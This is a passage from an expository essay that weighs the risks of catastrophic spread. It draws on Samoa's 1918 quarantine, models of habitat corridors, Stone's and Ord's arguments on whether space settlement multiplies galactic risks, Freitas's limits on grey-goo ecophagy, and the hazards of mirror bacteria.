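Wild devils have not died out either, and the reason is uncertain. A 2020 study in *Science* by Austin Patton and colleagues inferred from tumour genomes that the disease's reproduction number had fallen from about 3.5 to about 1, which would mean that its spread was levelling off. A 2024 paper by Maximilian Stammnitz and colleagues re-examined the genetic evidence and found no support for that decline. If the 2020 study is right, releasing captive devils with no experience of the disease could make the outbreak worse by supplying new hosts. The insurance population remains more important if the 2024 paper is right.

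We can infer little about a machine from either outcome. The tumour cannot live long outside a devil, so a fence or a stretch of sea keeps it out. Devils that die slowly can also still breed and pass on any resistance, but the rock and metal that a machine consumes do not evolve.

### Samoa in 1918

In Samoa, the influenza pandemic of 1918 allows a rough comparison between an open and a closed site. New Zealand ran Western Samoa, and the US Navy ran American Samoa, less than a hundred miles to the east. The two populations shared a language and way of life, and there is little reason to think that one was much more resistant to influenza than the other.

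On 7 November 1918 the steamer *Talune* arrived in Western Samoa from Auckland with sick passengers aboard, and the authorities let people ashore. The influenza epidemic that followed killed about 8,500 people, or 22% of the population, most of them within two months.

John Poyer, the governor of American Samoa, heard about the pandemic by radio and imposed a strict quarantine on arriving ships. Samoans patrolled the coast to turn back boats from the western islands. American Samoa, which had about 8,000 people, recorded no deaths from the pandemic. At Western Samoa's death rate, about 1,750 of them would have died.

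The radio link carried a warning but could not carry the virus, while Maersk's network carried the worm along with its ordinary traffic. Backups can therefore stay in contact safely if the channel between them cannot transmit whatever is spreading, but choosing such a channel requires knowing what that is.

Two territories are a small sample, and the one that closed its port might have been lucky. A 2008 study of 11 South Pacific jurisdictions by Melissa McLeod and colleagues found that the four with strict maritime quarantine delayed or kept out the 1918–19 influenza pandemic and had lower death rates than the others. Influenza reached Australia, one of the four, in 1919, but the delay may have helped, either because the virus had become milder or because the authorities had time to prepare.

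American Samoa kept its quarantine into 1920 and could then reopen because the pandemic had passed elsewhere. Waiting would not have been enough against a machine that can lie dormant. The quarantine also depended on watching ships and boats, which would offer little protection against replicators small enough to arrive on the wind.

### Corridors between habitats

Isolation saved American Samoa, but it also prevents rescue. Ecologists have studied this trade-off because they often join habitat patches with corridors, so that animals can recolonise a patch where their species has died out. In *Disease in Metapopulation Models* (1996), George Hess asked what happens to a metapopulation, a set of separate populations linked by migration, if the migrating animals carry a disease.

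A simple version of Hess's model shows the problem. Let S be the share of patches with healthy populations and I the share with infected ones, so that 1 − S − I are empty. Each occupied patch sends out migrants at a rate m. Migrants from healthy patches can resettle empty ones. Migrants from infected patches can do so too, but they bring the disease with them, and they infect any healthy patch that they reach. Suppose that healthy populations die out at a rate of 0.1 a year and infected ones at 0.5. Then

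dS/dt = mS(1 − S − I) − mSI − 0.1S

dI/dt = mI(1 − S − I) + mSI − 0.5I.

If m is 0.1 or less, the species eventually dies out everywhere, even without disease, because migrants arrive too rarely to replace lost populations. In the long run, half the patches are occupied at m = 0.2 and 80% at m = 0.5. Above 0.5 the disease can persist, and more movement reduces the share of occupied patches, until at m = 0.9 only 44% are occupied and all of them are infected. Beyond that, faster resettlement raises the share again, but it returns to 80% only when m reaches 2.5.

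Corridors therefore help up to a point, then do harm over a wide range of movement rates. A deadlier disease needs more movement to persist, because it tends to wipe out the population in a patch before migrants can carry it onward. The diseases most dangerous to such a network spread easily and kill slowly.

Hess assumed that an infected patch stays infected until its population dies out, and that the disease comes only from other patches of the same species. Hamish McCallum and Andrew Dobson changed both assumptions in *Disease, habitat fragmentation and conservation* (2002). They let some patches recover and become resistant, and added a second species that harbours the disease. In both cases they found that the benefits of corridors far exceeded the risk from extra transmission. Julia Gog, Rosie Woodroffe and Jonathan Swinton also concluded in 2002 that corridors are less likely to do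 harm when infection comes from another host.

With the numbers above, if another species infects every patch whether or not the corridors are open, the share of occupied patches is 1 − 0.5/m. That share is zero at m = 0.5 and rises as movement increases. Closing the corridors would therefore keep animals from recolonizing empty patches without keeping the disease out.

This is a good reason for conservationists not to give up corridors merely because they might carry disease. But it applies poorly to a replicator that consumes its sites, because in every version of the model, migrants can resettle a patch after its population dies out. If the replicator has consumed the habitat too, migrants have nothing to resettle, and the corridor can still spread the loss to another patch.

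## Does adding settlements lower the risk or raise it?

In Hess's model, more movement between habitats helps a species up to a point and then harms it. The number of settlements could affect a civilisation in a similar way. People in each new settlement could help restore the others, but someone there could also start a disaster that spreads to them all.

### Stone's argument

Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) examines "galactic x-risks", events that could destroy the long-term potential of a spacefaring civilisation of any size. Examples include self-copying machines and vacuum decay, which could reach settlements at almost any distance. Stone excludes one-off disasters such as asteroid impacts and supernovae, because a civilisation could eventually outgrow them by spreading through the galaxy.

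If such disasters are possible, Stone argues, one will almost certainly happen eventually. Suppose that each settlement has a chance p of starting one in any century. With n settlements, the chance that at least one of them does so within t centuries is

1 − (1 − p)^(nt).

If p is one in a billion and there are a million settlements, the probability of disaster is 63% after 1,000 centuries and 99% after 5,000. A single settlement with the same p would take a billion centuries to reach 63%. Any constant risk becomes nearly certain over unlimited time, even on one planet, so the extra settlements make the disaster come sooner.

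The science-fiction writer Charles Stross had made a related point in 2015, while discussing why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. He imagined malicious aliens who send out one von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds and sends them onward. The copies build powerful lasers and fire at any planet that shows signs of technology. If nobody could stop the probes, one group of such aliens would be enough to empty the galaxy of interplanetary civilisations, however many peaceful ones there were.

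Stone applies this to humanity's own descendants. Whoever released the probes would probably die too, so conquest is an unlikely motive. He thinks the most likely motive is a wish to end suffering on a vast scale, but the calculation is the same if the cause is malice or an accident.

For each of ten threats, he also guessed the chance that it is possible and the chance that it would end a galactic civilisation once it began. The last column below shows their product.

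| Threat | Possible | Would end a galactic civilisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | 68% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% | 10% |
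| Interactions with other universes | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Societal collapse or loss of value | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | 5% |

If the ten threats were independent, the chance that at least one is both possible and fatal would be 99.6%. This is why Stone considers it extremely likely that such a threat exists, but the figure is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. The three highest estimates alone give 98%, and all three depend on his belief that attack will beat defence at the limits of technology. He admits most people he has discussed this with disagree. If he is wrong, all three estimates fall together, and the other seven alone give 74%.

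Even that depends heavily on vacuum decay. One reader objected that Stone had based his 50% on a survey about whether vacuum decay is possible in principle, and that respondents to the same survey gave significantly lower odds that anyone could trigger it. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything that physics permits. The reader offered a black hole of 10^100 kilograms as a counterexample. Physicists can predict how it would behave, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms.

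Stone gave most of the speculative physics a flat 10% to reflect his uncertainty, and said that a conservative figure would be closer to 1%. But he also assumed that his list contains fewer than half of the real threats. When readers asked how sure he was of the claim in his title, he said just over 50%.

### Ord's model

Toby Ord replied that settling more star systems would multiply some risks, not just fail to protect against them. If 100 billion systems could each trigger vacuum decay, the civilisation would face as much of that risk every century as a single system would in 100 billion centuries. He proposed a simple model to compare this added risk with the benefit of having more backups.

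In each century, each planet has an independent chance q of destroying civilisation on that planet alone, and an independent chance g of destroying it on every planet. As long as one planet survives the century, its people can restore the rest. With N planets, the total risk per century is

1 − (1 − q^N)(1 − g)^N,

which is close to q^N + gN when both terms are small. The first term is the familiar chance of losing every site separately, and it shrinks as N grows. The second grows with N.

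Ord's example sets q at 10% and g at one in a million.

| Planets | All lost separately | One destroys all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.0004% | 0.0104% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 0.0008% | 0.0008% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 63% | 63% |

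The risk is lowest with six planets. At about 105,000 planets, it is back to the 10% that a single planet would face. At a million planets, the risk is 63% rather than the 100% given by gN, because several planets would trigger a disaster in some centuries and none would in others.

To find the best number for other values, treat N as continuous. Adding a planet changes the total risk at the rate

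g − q^N × ln(1/q).

The risk is lowest where this rate is zero, so q^N = g / ln(1/q). Taking logarithms gives

N = ln(ln(1/q) / g) / ln(1/q).

For q = 10% and g = one in a million, N is about 6.4. The number of planets must be whole, and six gives a slightly lower risk (7.0 in a million) than seven (7.1 in a million).

If g is one in a thousand, the formula gives about 3.4, and three planets are best. The total risk is then 0.4%, compared with 1.2% for two planets and 0.41% for four. A thousandfold rise in g only halves the best number of planets, but it makes the lowest achievable risk almost 600 times higher. The best number is larger when each planet is weaker, reaching 19 with q at 50% and g back at one in a million.

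Ord chose the values for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones. Still, a second planet lowers the total risk whenever g is less than q − q^2, which is 9% if q is 10%. Under most plausible assumptions, then, a few settlements lower the risk in this model, but very large numbers raise it unless g is extremely small.

Safety standards designed for one planet can be too weak for many. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), the astronomer Milan Ćirković describes an "asteroid test", which accepts a man-made risk if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural risk. That is traditionally extinction by asteroid, at about one in 100 million per year, or one in a million per century, the same as Ord's g. A million planets that each only just met this standard would together face a 63% risk every century. To keep the total at 1% in a civilisation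 of 100 billion systems, each system's risk could be no more than about one in ten trillion per century.

The second term also changes what it takes to survive for ever. If losses are independent, it is enough for the number of sites to grow logarithmically with time. But if g stays constant, the sum of gN over all future centuries is infinite, so total loss is eventually certain even with a fixed number of planets. If a civilisation expands at a steady speed in all directions, the number of settlements grows with the cube of time, and g must fall faster than 1/t^4 for the sum to stay finite. Cutting g by a fixed fraction every century would achieve this, but people would have to keep doing it indefinitely.

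### Do the risks really add up?

By early 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog had named Stone's idea the "vulnerable universe hypothesis". In a follow-up that year, Stone wrote that the danger comes from having many actors in space who can each start such a disaster and whose values and behaviour can diverge. The danger shrinks if any of these conditions fails.

The calculation also assumes that g is above zero. Another reader thought Stone had treated the chances in different centuries as more independent than they are, and compared them to tosses of a coin that might have heads on both sides. Suppose there is a 50% chance that physics rules out every disaster of this kind, and a 50% chance that g is one in a million. The overall risk then can't exceed 50%, no matter how many settlements there are or how long they last.

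Long survival would be evidence that g is zero. If a million settlements lasted three centuries, they would have had three million chances for a disaster. If g were one in a million, they would have had only a 5% chance of surviving, so an initial 50% probability that g is zero would rise to 95%.

Stone answered that a civilisation would need to distinguish a coin that always lands heads from one that lands heads 99.9999999% of the time. It could learn almost nothing from those three million chances about whether g is zero or one in ten trillion, and with 100 billion settlements, a g of one in ten trillion still means a 1% risk per century. A good record is also evidence only about the technology people had when they set it. Gottlieb similarly warns that humanity's hundreds of thousands of years without a fatal natural disaster are weak evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons, which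 have existed for less than a century.

Earth's survival is weak evidence that galactic disasters are harder to start than Stone believes. Other civilisations would have had billions of years to arise before humanity, and none has destroyed the Earth. But there may be no other civilisations nearby, and if a disaster had already reached a region, nobody there would be left to notice it. Destruction that began far away could also still be on its way, since nothing travels faster than light.

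Settlements might also be very similar to one another. If the same AI system ran all of them with the same instructions, probably either all or none would trigger a disaster, and the second term would stay near g instead of growing to gN. But a fault that destroyed one planet would then tend to destroy the others too, so the first term would stay near q. Similarity therefore helps only if the settlements all avoid triggering disasters but don't all have the same faults. If both kinds of risk were completely correlated, the total would be about q + g, or 10% in Ord's example, however many planets there were.

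Shared values might provide that restraint. Stone considers this one of the strongest reasons to worry less. If advanced civilisations tend to reach the same moral conclusions, the only one they need to share is that nobody should risk destroying everyone. Such agreement would reduce deliberate destruction more than accidents, which Ord expects to multiply even among well-coordinated, well-meaning settlements. If half of g came from accidents, perfect agreement would halve g, raising the best number of planets in Ord's example only from six to seven. Agreement would not help if civilisations all concluded that ending suffering justifies destroying everyone.

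Ord also distinguishes between adding people and adding independently governed star systems. Doubling the population of a well-governed system need not double its chance of triggering vacuum decay, because its institutions can restrain its most reckless citizens. Doubling the number of independent systems might double the overall chance, since any one of them could decide to take the risk. The N in the first term is the number of sites that could restore the others, while the N in the second is the number of independent authorities able to start a disaster. If only 1,000 of a million planets were able to start one, the risk per century would be 0.1% instead of 63%.

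The number of places where a disaster could start matters on Earth too. If a national laboratory could start one, the world's nearly 200 states would already multiply the risk.

In the comments on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a reader argued that copies spread across space under one government would make local damage temporary, as long as enough matter remained elsewhere for rebuilding. Stone agreed. A common government could lower both terms by organising restoration and reducing the number of independent authorities. But a failure of that government would be a common-cause failure for every planet under it.

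### Would settlements fight one another?

Critics of space settlement had usually worried about war. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018 that settlers would diverge into separate species with their own cultures, religions and politics. Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a common ruler live in constant fear of attack, and Torres followed him in concluding that these civilisations would be trapped in anxiety and conflict and would suffer greatly. Torres wrote in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, published in *Nautilus*, that the political scientist Daniel Deudney's forthcoming book *Dark Skies* had inspired the *Futures* article.

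Deudney's 2020 book adds several dangers to that of war between settlements. People able to deflect asteroids could aim them at a planet. Settlers might abandon limits on dangerous technology or invent new hazards, and life in sealed habitats might encourage totalitarian rule. He opposes large-scale settlement but would keep satellites and other space activities that protect the Earth.

Distance seems likely to make it hard for settlements to share a government. Gottlieb cites Kevin Kohler's estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can extend to places about three months away by message and six months away by army. Mars is within that range, but a message to the nearest star beyond the Sun would take at least 4.2 years. Ćirković instead claims that delays of years or decades would be comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people lived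 much longer. More historical evidence supports Kohler's limit, although future institutions may not resemble empires.

But weak government does not by itself make settlement more dangerous than staying on one planet. In Ord's model, ordinary wars between planets raise q, say from 10% to 50%. If losses were independent, six planets would then have a 1.6% chance of all being lost in the same century, still well below the original 10% for one planet. Wars often involve several sides, so the losses would probably be linked and the real figure higher. War would have to reach nearly every settlement to cancel the benefit altogether. Weapons that copied themselves could do that, and they would then belong in g with Stone's other disasters.

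In a 2019 paper replying to Torres, Ćirković argues that aggression comes from natural selection and that descendants who could copy their minds at will might stop being aggressive. That is possible, but they could still have incompatible goals. He concedes this and asks Torres to show that such conflicts would lead to war.

He is more convincing about plunder. An attacking fleet would have to cross enormous distances to reach defenders who had supplies nearby and could destroy whatever it came for. Anyone who wanted resources could more easily take them from the billions of undefended stars. *Space settlement and the time of perils* also points out, in answer to Torres and Deudney, that travel between planets would be slow. This would give defenders time to prepare, although it would also delay help from allies.

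Torres had mentioned weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković dismisses them by calculating the energy they would need. Pulling the stars of the Milky Way apart would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, as much as converting more than 3,000 Sun-like stars entirely into energy would release. This is a good argument against destruction by a single enormous blow, but it doesn't apply to replicators, which could kill the inhabitants without moving any stars.

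Ćirković also doubts that fanatics would send armies between the stars, because they could spread their ideas with fewer resources by radio or as self-reproducing software. He expects defences to improve along with the threat, as they do against computer viruses. But if he is right about the fanatics, the most likely attack is one that copies itself.

His other main objection is that Torres's argument would condemn diversity on Earth as well. Technology may produce very different kinds of people even if no one leaves, and hostile groups can reach each other far more easily on one planet than across space. Preventing such differences would take a repressive government, and he considers suppressing freedom a great harm in itself. This is a strong reply to the claim that differences lead to war, but it is less effective against Stone and Ord, whose argument applies even if the settlements are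 all alike and at peace.

Kenneth Roy, a retired engineer who reviewed *Dark Skies*, thinks that people will develop nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering with or without space settlement. He suggests doing the riskiest work in isolated space laboratories that could be destroyed if something escaped. But he accepts Deudney's point about individuals, and asks how to protect the Earth from one deranged person in control of an asteroid or a starship. He calls a space shuttle travelling at a tenth of the speed of light a planet killer. This is an exaggeration, since a 100-tonne ship at that speed would carry the energy of about 10,000 megatons of TNT, thousands of times less than the impact at the end of the Cretaceous. It would still be a terrible weapon, but its reach would be fixed, so additional planets would help against it.

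Gottlieb asks whether each danger Deudney describes would be worse if people settled space than if they stayed on Earth. Settlers could aim asteroids at planets, but bases around the solar system could also deflect natural ones sooner. Colonists would have no reason to relax their rules on superintelligent AI, because they would know that distance doesn't protect them from it. He suspects that war between peoples who no longer share values is a real danger, and he accepts that settlement would create some hazards nobody has foreseen. If pressed, he would say that humanity should settle space, though without much confidence.

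In his comparison, he considers whether a technology would arrive anyway, and often concludes that it would. But in Ord's model, the risk from such a technology also depends on how many independent settlements have it.

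## How fast could replicators overrun a planet?

Stone ranks self-copying machines second among the threats to a galactic civilisation. The best-known version of this fear comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the engineer Eric Drexler imagined an assembler, a molecular-sized machine that builds things by putting molecules in place. He asked how long one assembler would take to build another.

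Drexler assumed that an assembler made of a billion atoms could place a million atoms a second, so it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. He compared this with the time a bacterium takes under good conditions, in a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. If every copy also copies itself, the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there are 2^36 assemblers, or about 69 billion, weighing about a milligram in total. If nothing stopped the doubling, they would weigh a tonne after about 18 hours and as much as the Earth after about 38.

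Drexler imagined his replicator in a bottle of chemicals, which he said would run dry long before then. With a kilogram of usable chemicals, growth would stop after about 15 hours. In a 1987 retelling in the magazine Compute!, the replicators were in "air or mud" instead of a bottle, and they outweighed the solar system after a couple of days.

Assuming unlimited doubling is misleading because each doubling needs as much material and energy as all the earlier ones together. To reach the mass of the Earth, the replicators would have to convert half the planet in the last 17 minutes. If they gave off 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat per kilogram, which Drexler later thought typical for such machines, they would release heat nearly 800 times as fast as the Sun does. Replicators could multiply at the rate given by the doubling time while they are few. After that, their growth depends on how fast they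 can get material and energy and lose heat.

Drexler still thought the danger was serious. He warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. This became known as the grey goo problem.

### The limits on ecophagy

Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) was the first systematic attempt to calculate how fast grey goo could spread. Freitas used the word "ecophagy" for the consumption of an ecosystem by replicating machines.

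Freitas estimated that the smallest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10^15 kg, of which 23% is carbon, so machines made mostly of carbon could reach a total mass of about 1.2 × 10^15 kg. They would reach that mass in just over two hours if they started from one machine and grew unhindered. Freitas then worked out what would slow them down.

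Most of the planet contains too little usable energy to power replicators. Radioactivity in ordinary rock supplies less than 3 × 10^−7 watts per cubic metre, while the machines would need 10^5 to 10^9. Living matter contains both carbon and energy. On land it holds about 100 MJ per square metre, ten times what visible sunlight delivers in a clear eight-hour day. Replicators would therefore probably not consume their way through a mountain to reach a seed vault inside it, but any that got in through the entrance could use the seeds for both material and energy.

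Scarce chemical elements could also slow the machines down. Published designs were 4% to 8% sulphur by weight, while the human body, which Freitas took as typical of living things, is only 0.2%. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, stretching the two hours to three and a half days, though a design that needed less sulphur would be delayed less.

Distance would slow an accidental release from one place more than an attack from many. Machines drifting at a typical wind speed of 10 metres per second would take nearly a month to spread around the world from one place. If an attacker released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites, they would take about six hours, or about 40 minutes from a million sites.

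### The heat budget

Freitas found the strictest limit in waste heat. At 100 MJ for each kilogram of living matter, converting the whole 5 × 10^15 kg would release 5 × 10^23 joules, and he counted all of it in the last doubling. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more. He put the incoming sunlight at 1.75 × 10^17 watts and the outgoing heat at 2.8 × 10^7 × T^4 watts, where T is the average surface temperature in kelvins. If E is the heat released, the last doubling must take at least

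t = E / (2.8 × 10^7 × T^4 − 1.75 × 10^17) seconds.

Without replicators, the two terms in brackets balance at about 281 K, or 8 °C. This is colder than the real Earth because the formula leaves out greenhouse gases. With 4 °C of warming, T is 285 K and the Earth can lose an extra 9.7 × 10^15 watts, so

t = (5 × 10^23) / (9.7 × 10^15) ≈ 5.1 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 20 months. Freitas gave this as the time for a slow conversion, because he thought that climate monitoring would detect 4 °C of warming immediately. Faster replicators would make the planet hotter and so be easier to detect. The same formula gives the following minimum times for the last doubling.

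| Average temperature | At 100 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (4 °C warmer) | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (19 °C warmer) | 16 weeks | 11 days | 2.7 hours |
| 320 K (39 °C warmer) | 7 weeks | 5 days | 70 minutes |
| 373 K (water boils) | 16 days | 38 hours | 23 minutes |

The last column comes from Drexler's theoretical minimum for energy loss, and Freitas knew of no design that could approach it.

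Once the replicators reach the heat limit, they can add mass only at a constant rate. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the one before, so all the heat-limited doublings together take about twice as long as the last one. At 300 K and 100 MJ/kg, replicators that copy themselves every 100 seconds would multiply freely for less than two hours and convert 0.001% of living matter. Converting the rest would take about seven months. The 20-month figure omits this factor of two, which would raise it to more than three years.

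A different correction shortens the time. Freitas calculated elsewhere in the paper that burning all living biomass would release about 10^23 joules, a fifth of the heat in his budget. Replicators that live on biomass can't release more heat than it contains, and any sunlight they used would have warmed the Earth anyway. With 4 °C of warming, the Earth could lose 10^23 joules in about four months. By his own figures, a complete conversion at 100 MJ/kg could take months rather than years.

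The budget also applies to the planet as a whole. Replicators could probably consume a single forest or refuge much faster, because wind can carry heat away from one site, as it does from a fire.

Replicators could stay cooler by working more slowly, but living things would then grow back. Freitas estimated that ecosystems could replace between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year, so replicators would have to consume biomass faster than that to reduce the total.

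### Replicators in the air, on rock and in hiding

Some replicators might first multiply in the air rather than on living things, building themselves from carbon dioxide, water vapour and nitrogen and using sunlight for power. Freitas calculated that they would need to be about half a micrometre across to withstand ultraviolet light, and that one this size would take about 46 minutes to copy itself. After 1.85 days they would dim sunlight by 1%, which instruments could detect, and after two days they would cover the whole sky. Defenders would have about three and a half hours between the 1% dimming and full coverage.

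This calculation ignores the time the machines would need to spread around the world, so a two-day blackout would require releases at many sites. Once the machines shaded one another, they would grow more slowly and need another 72 days to use up the remaining carbon in the air. Seeds in a vault might survive, but nobody could grow them in the open until the sky cleared.

Machines made of silicon, aluminium and iron could grow on bare rock. They would have plenty of material but would depend on sunlight, so even if they covered all the land from the start, they would need about 2.6 years to equal the mass of living things and would by then have converted roughly the top centimetre of the ground. On the seabed, replicators could use methane and dissolved carbon dioxide, which hold more than ten times as much carbon as the living world, and then move onto land in large numbers. Freitas thought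 thermometers could detect them once they weighed about 20,000 tonnes.

Replicators could be harder to stop if someone designed them to multiply quietly and attack later. While they multiply, they have to gather material and avoid detection, whereas defenders can concentrate on destroying them. Once they switch from copying to destroying, Freitas thought that only defences prepared in advance would remain fully effective. If they lay dormant between the two stages, they would give off very little heat, so thermal monitoring would probably miss them.

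### Does a warning give enough time?

Freitas concluded that careful monitoring could detect every kind of ecophagy he had examined early enough for an effective defence. The following month, the computer scientist Hal Finney welcomed the calculations in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) but argued that they did not support such a reassuring conclusion.

Finney called the 20-month case absurd because it assumes that replicators could consume the biosphere without being noticed. People would notice the loss of New York regardless of the average temperature. Once people had detected the replicators, keeping them slow would serve no purpose.

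He also thought 100 MJ/kg was too high. Drexler had meant the figure for machines not designed to save energy, but an attacker who wanted to avoid detection would try hard to save it. Plants use only 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon. At 10 MJ/kg, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks.

Finney's most important criticism is that detecting replicators does not guarantee that people can stop them. Freitas described a defence in which about 10^21 tiny robots would inspect every cell on Earth, apart from bacteria, about once a year. Such a system would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, yet Freitas assumed attackers less efficient than green plants. If someone could build replicators before the defence existed, a warning of weeks or months might not help. The heat budget is therefore much better evidence that replicators could not consume the planet in an afternoon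 than that people could stop them.

### Could anyone build one?

All of these calculations assume that such a machine can exist. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that Drexler's assembler could not exist. He reasoned that it would have to hold many atoms at once to control a chemical reaction. Its fingers would also be made of atoms, so he argued that they would be too fat to fit into the reaction space and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

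Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules and bring them together in the right position. Ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells, show that molecular machines can make complicated things. In their 2003 debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water.

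Living cells prove that something built from molecules can copy itself, but not that a machine made of diamond-like material could do so while consuming almost anything. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, suspects that replicators must trade generality for speed. Bacteria copy themselves quickly but depend on other organisms for food, while a lichen, which may be the simplest self-sufficient replicator, grows slowly. He adds that perhaps no arrangement of, say, ten million carbon atoms can copy itself in practice.

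The fastest scenarios face a serious difficulty because they require a machine that can digest every kind of living matter and still copy itself about ten times as fast as the fastest bacteria. If copying took 100,000 seconds instead of 100, the two hours of unhindered growth would become about three months.

An accident looks even less likely. Freitas thought that designing such machines would take long, deliberate effort and that they were very unlikely to arise solely by accident. Drexler and Chris Phoenix reached a similar view in *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), arguing that a molecular factory would not need to move about, feed on natural materials or copy itself. Someone could still build a runaway replicator on purpose, but only with great difficulty and for little gain. They were more worried about other weapons made with the same technology, because these would be easier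 to build and more attractive to armies.

In 2025 and 2026, molecular manufacturing was still far from producing either the factory or the replicator. Scientists have moved single atoms on surfaces since 1989. In 2023, a team that included Nadrian Seeman and Paul Chaikin reported DNA robots that could assemble copies of themselves, but only from prepared pieces of DNA that the researchers supplied. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a molecular machine that finds its own materials in the wild and copies itself.

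### Mirror bacteria

Most of these doubts would not apply to a living replicator, because bacteria already find their own food, copy themselves and travel on the wind. Immune systems, viruses and predators normally keep bacteria in check, but they might have much less control over a mirror bacterium, a hypothetical organism built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life.

Many biological molecules could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form. Life on Earth builds proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and uses right-handed sugars. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, compares the fit between molecules to hands in gloves. A left glove doesn't fit a right hand, and an enzyme that works on one form often can't work on the other.

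In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. A 299-page technical report accompanied the article. Several members of the group had little professional reason to exaggerate the danger. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, they had seen making such organisms as a long-term scientific goal until their own analysis changed their minds.

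Mirror bacteria do not exist and could not evolve from ordinary ones, because evolution proceeds in small steps and can't reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that the immune systems of people, animals and plants evolved to recognise natural bacteria, as did the viruses and predators that attack bacteria. Mirror bacteria might evade all of these defences. They could then cause fatal infections in many species and spread through soil and water.

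Mirror bacteria would not need to grow unusually fast to overrun a planet. According to the technical report quoted by IFLScience, they should grow as fast as ordinary bacteria on nutrients that have no handedness. Such nutrients are scarcer than ordinary food, so mirror bacteria would probably grow more slowly in the wild, but they might also lose far fewer cells to viruses and predators. Suppose ordinary bacteria in some soil grow by 50% a day and lose as many cells as they gain, so their number stays the same. If mirror bacteria grew by only 5% a day and lost 1%, they would double about every 18 days and multiply more than a millionfold in a year, if they didn't run short of food first. These rates are invented, but they show why scarce food might not stop the spread.

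Medicine would offer limited help. Most antibiotics also depend on handedness, and WHO expects only a few existing ones to work. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* likewise reports that antibiotics bind less strongly to mirror bacterial targets in simulations. New drugs and vaccines for people should be possible, but producing enough in time would be extremely difficult, and WHO thinks protecting every affected species would probably be impossible. Releasing mirror-image viruses to attack the bacteria could reduce their numbers but had "little realistic prospect" of preventing large and irreversible harm, according to the technical report, as quoted by Micah Hanks in The Debrief.

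Heat would not be a useful warning sign of mirror bacteria, because they would live among ordinary bacteria and probably grow no faster. Scientists would have to look for their mirror-image molecules instead. A 2026 paper, *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, proposes an optical test for these.

#### Refuges and seed banks

Mirror bacteria would probably leave buildings, machines and digital archives usable, unlike self-replicating machines that consumed them for raw materials. Backups of living things would be in more danger. A frozen seed vault might keep its seeds alive, but they would grow into plants with the same immune systems as the crops that had died outside, so there would be nowhere safe to plant them.

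A sealed refuge could protect people as long as it kept the bacteria out of its air, water and soil. If the bacteria could live indefinitely in the environment, the occupants could not wait for the danger to pass, as American Samoa did with influenza. They would be like the Panamanian golden frogs, which remain in captivity because chytrid is still in their streams. To come out safely, the occupants would need an effective treatment, as well as crops and livestock that could survive outside.

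#### How certain is the danger?

Nobody has tested a mirror bacterium, so this is all inferred from ordinary biology. Michael Kay, a biochemist who took part in the warning, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was not yet enough information to estimate the risk definitively. The mismatch that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system could also make it worse at infecting. Many bacteria cause disease with proteins that fit the molecules on a host's cells, and the mirror versions might not fit. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, attributes a similar caution to British science advisers.

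*Synthetic Mirror Bacteria as a Frontier for Chiral Synthetic Biology and Biocontainment* points out that ordinary microbes would also compete for some of the same nutrients. This could slow the spread, but a bacterium with few enemies can persist on less food than one that constantly has to replace its losses. The outcome depends on how much the bacterium's handedness protects it and how much food it can't use as a result, and neither is known well enough to predict which effect would be larger.

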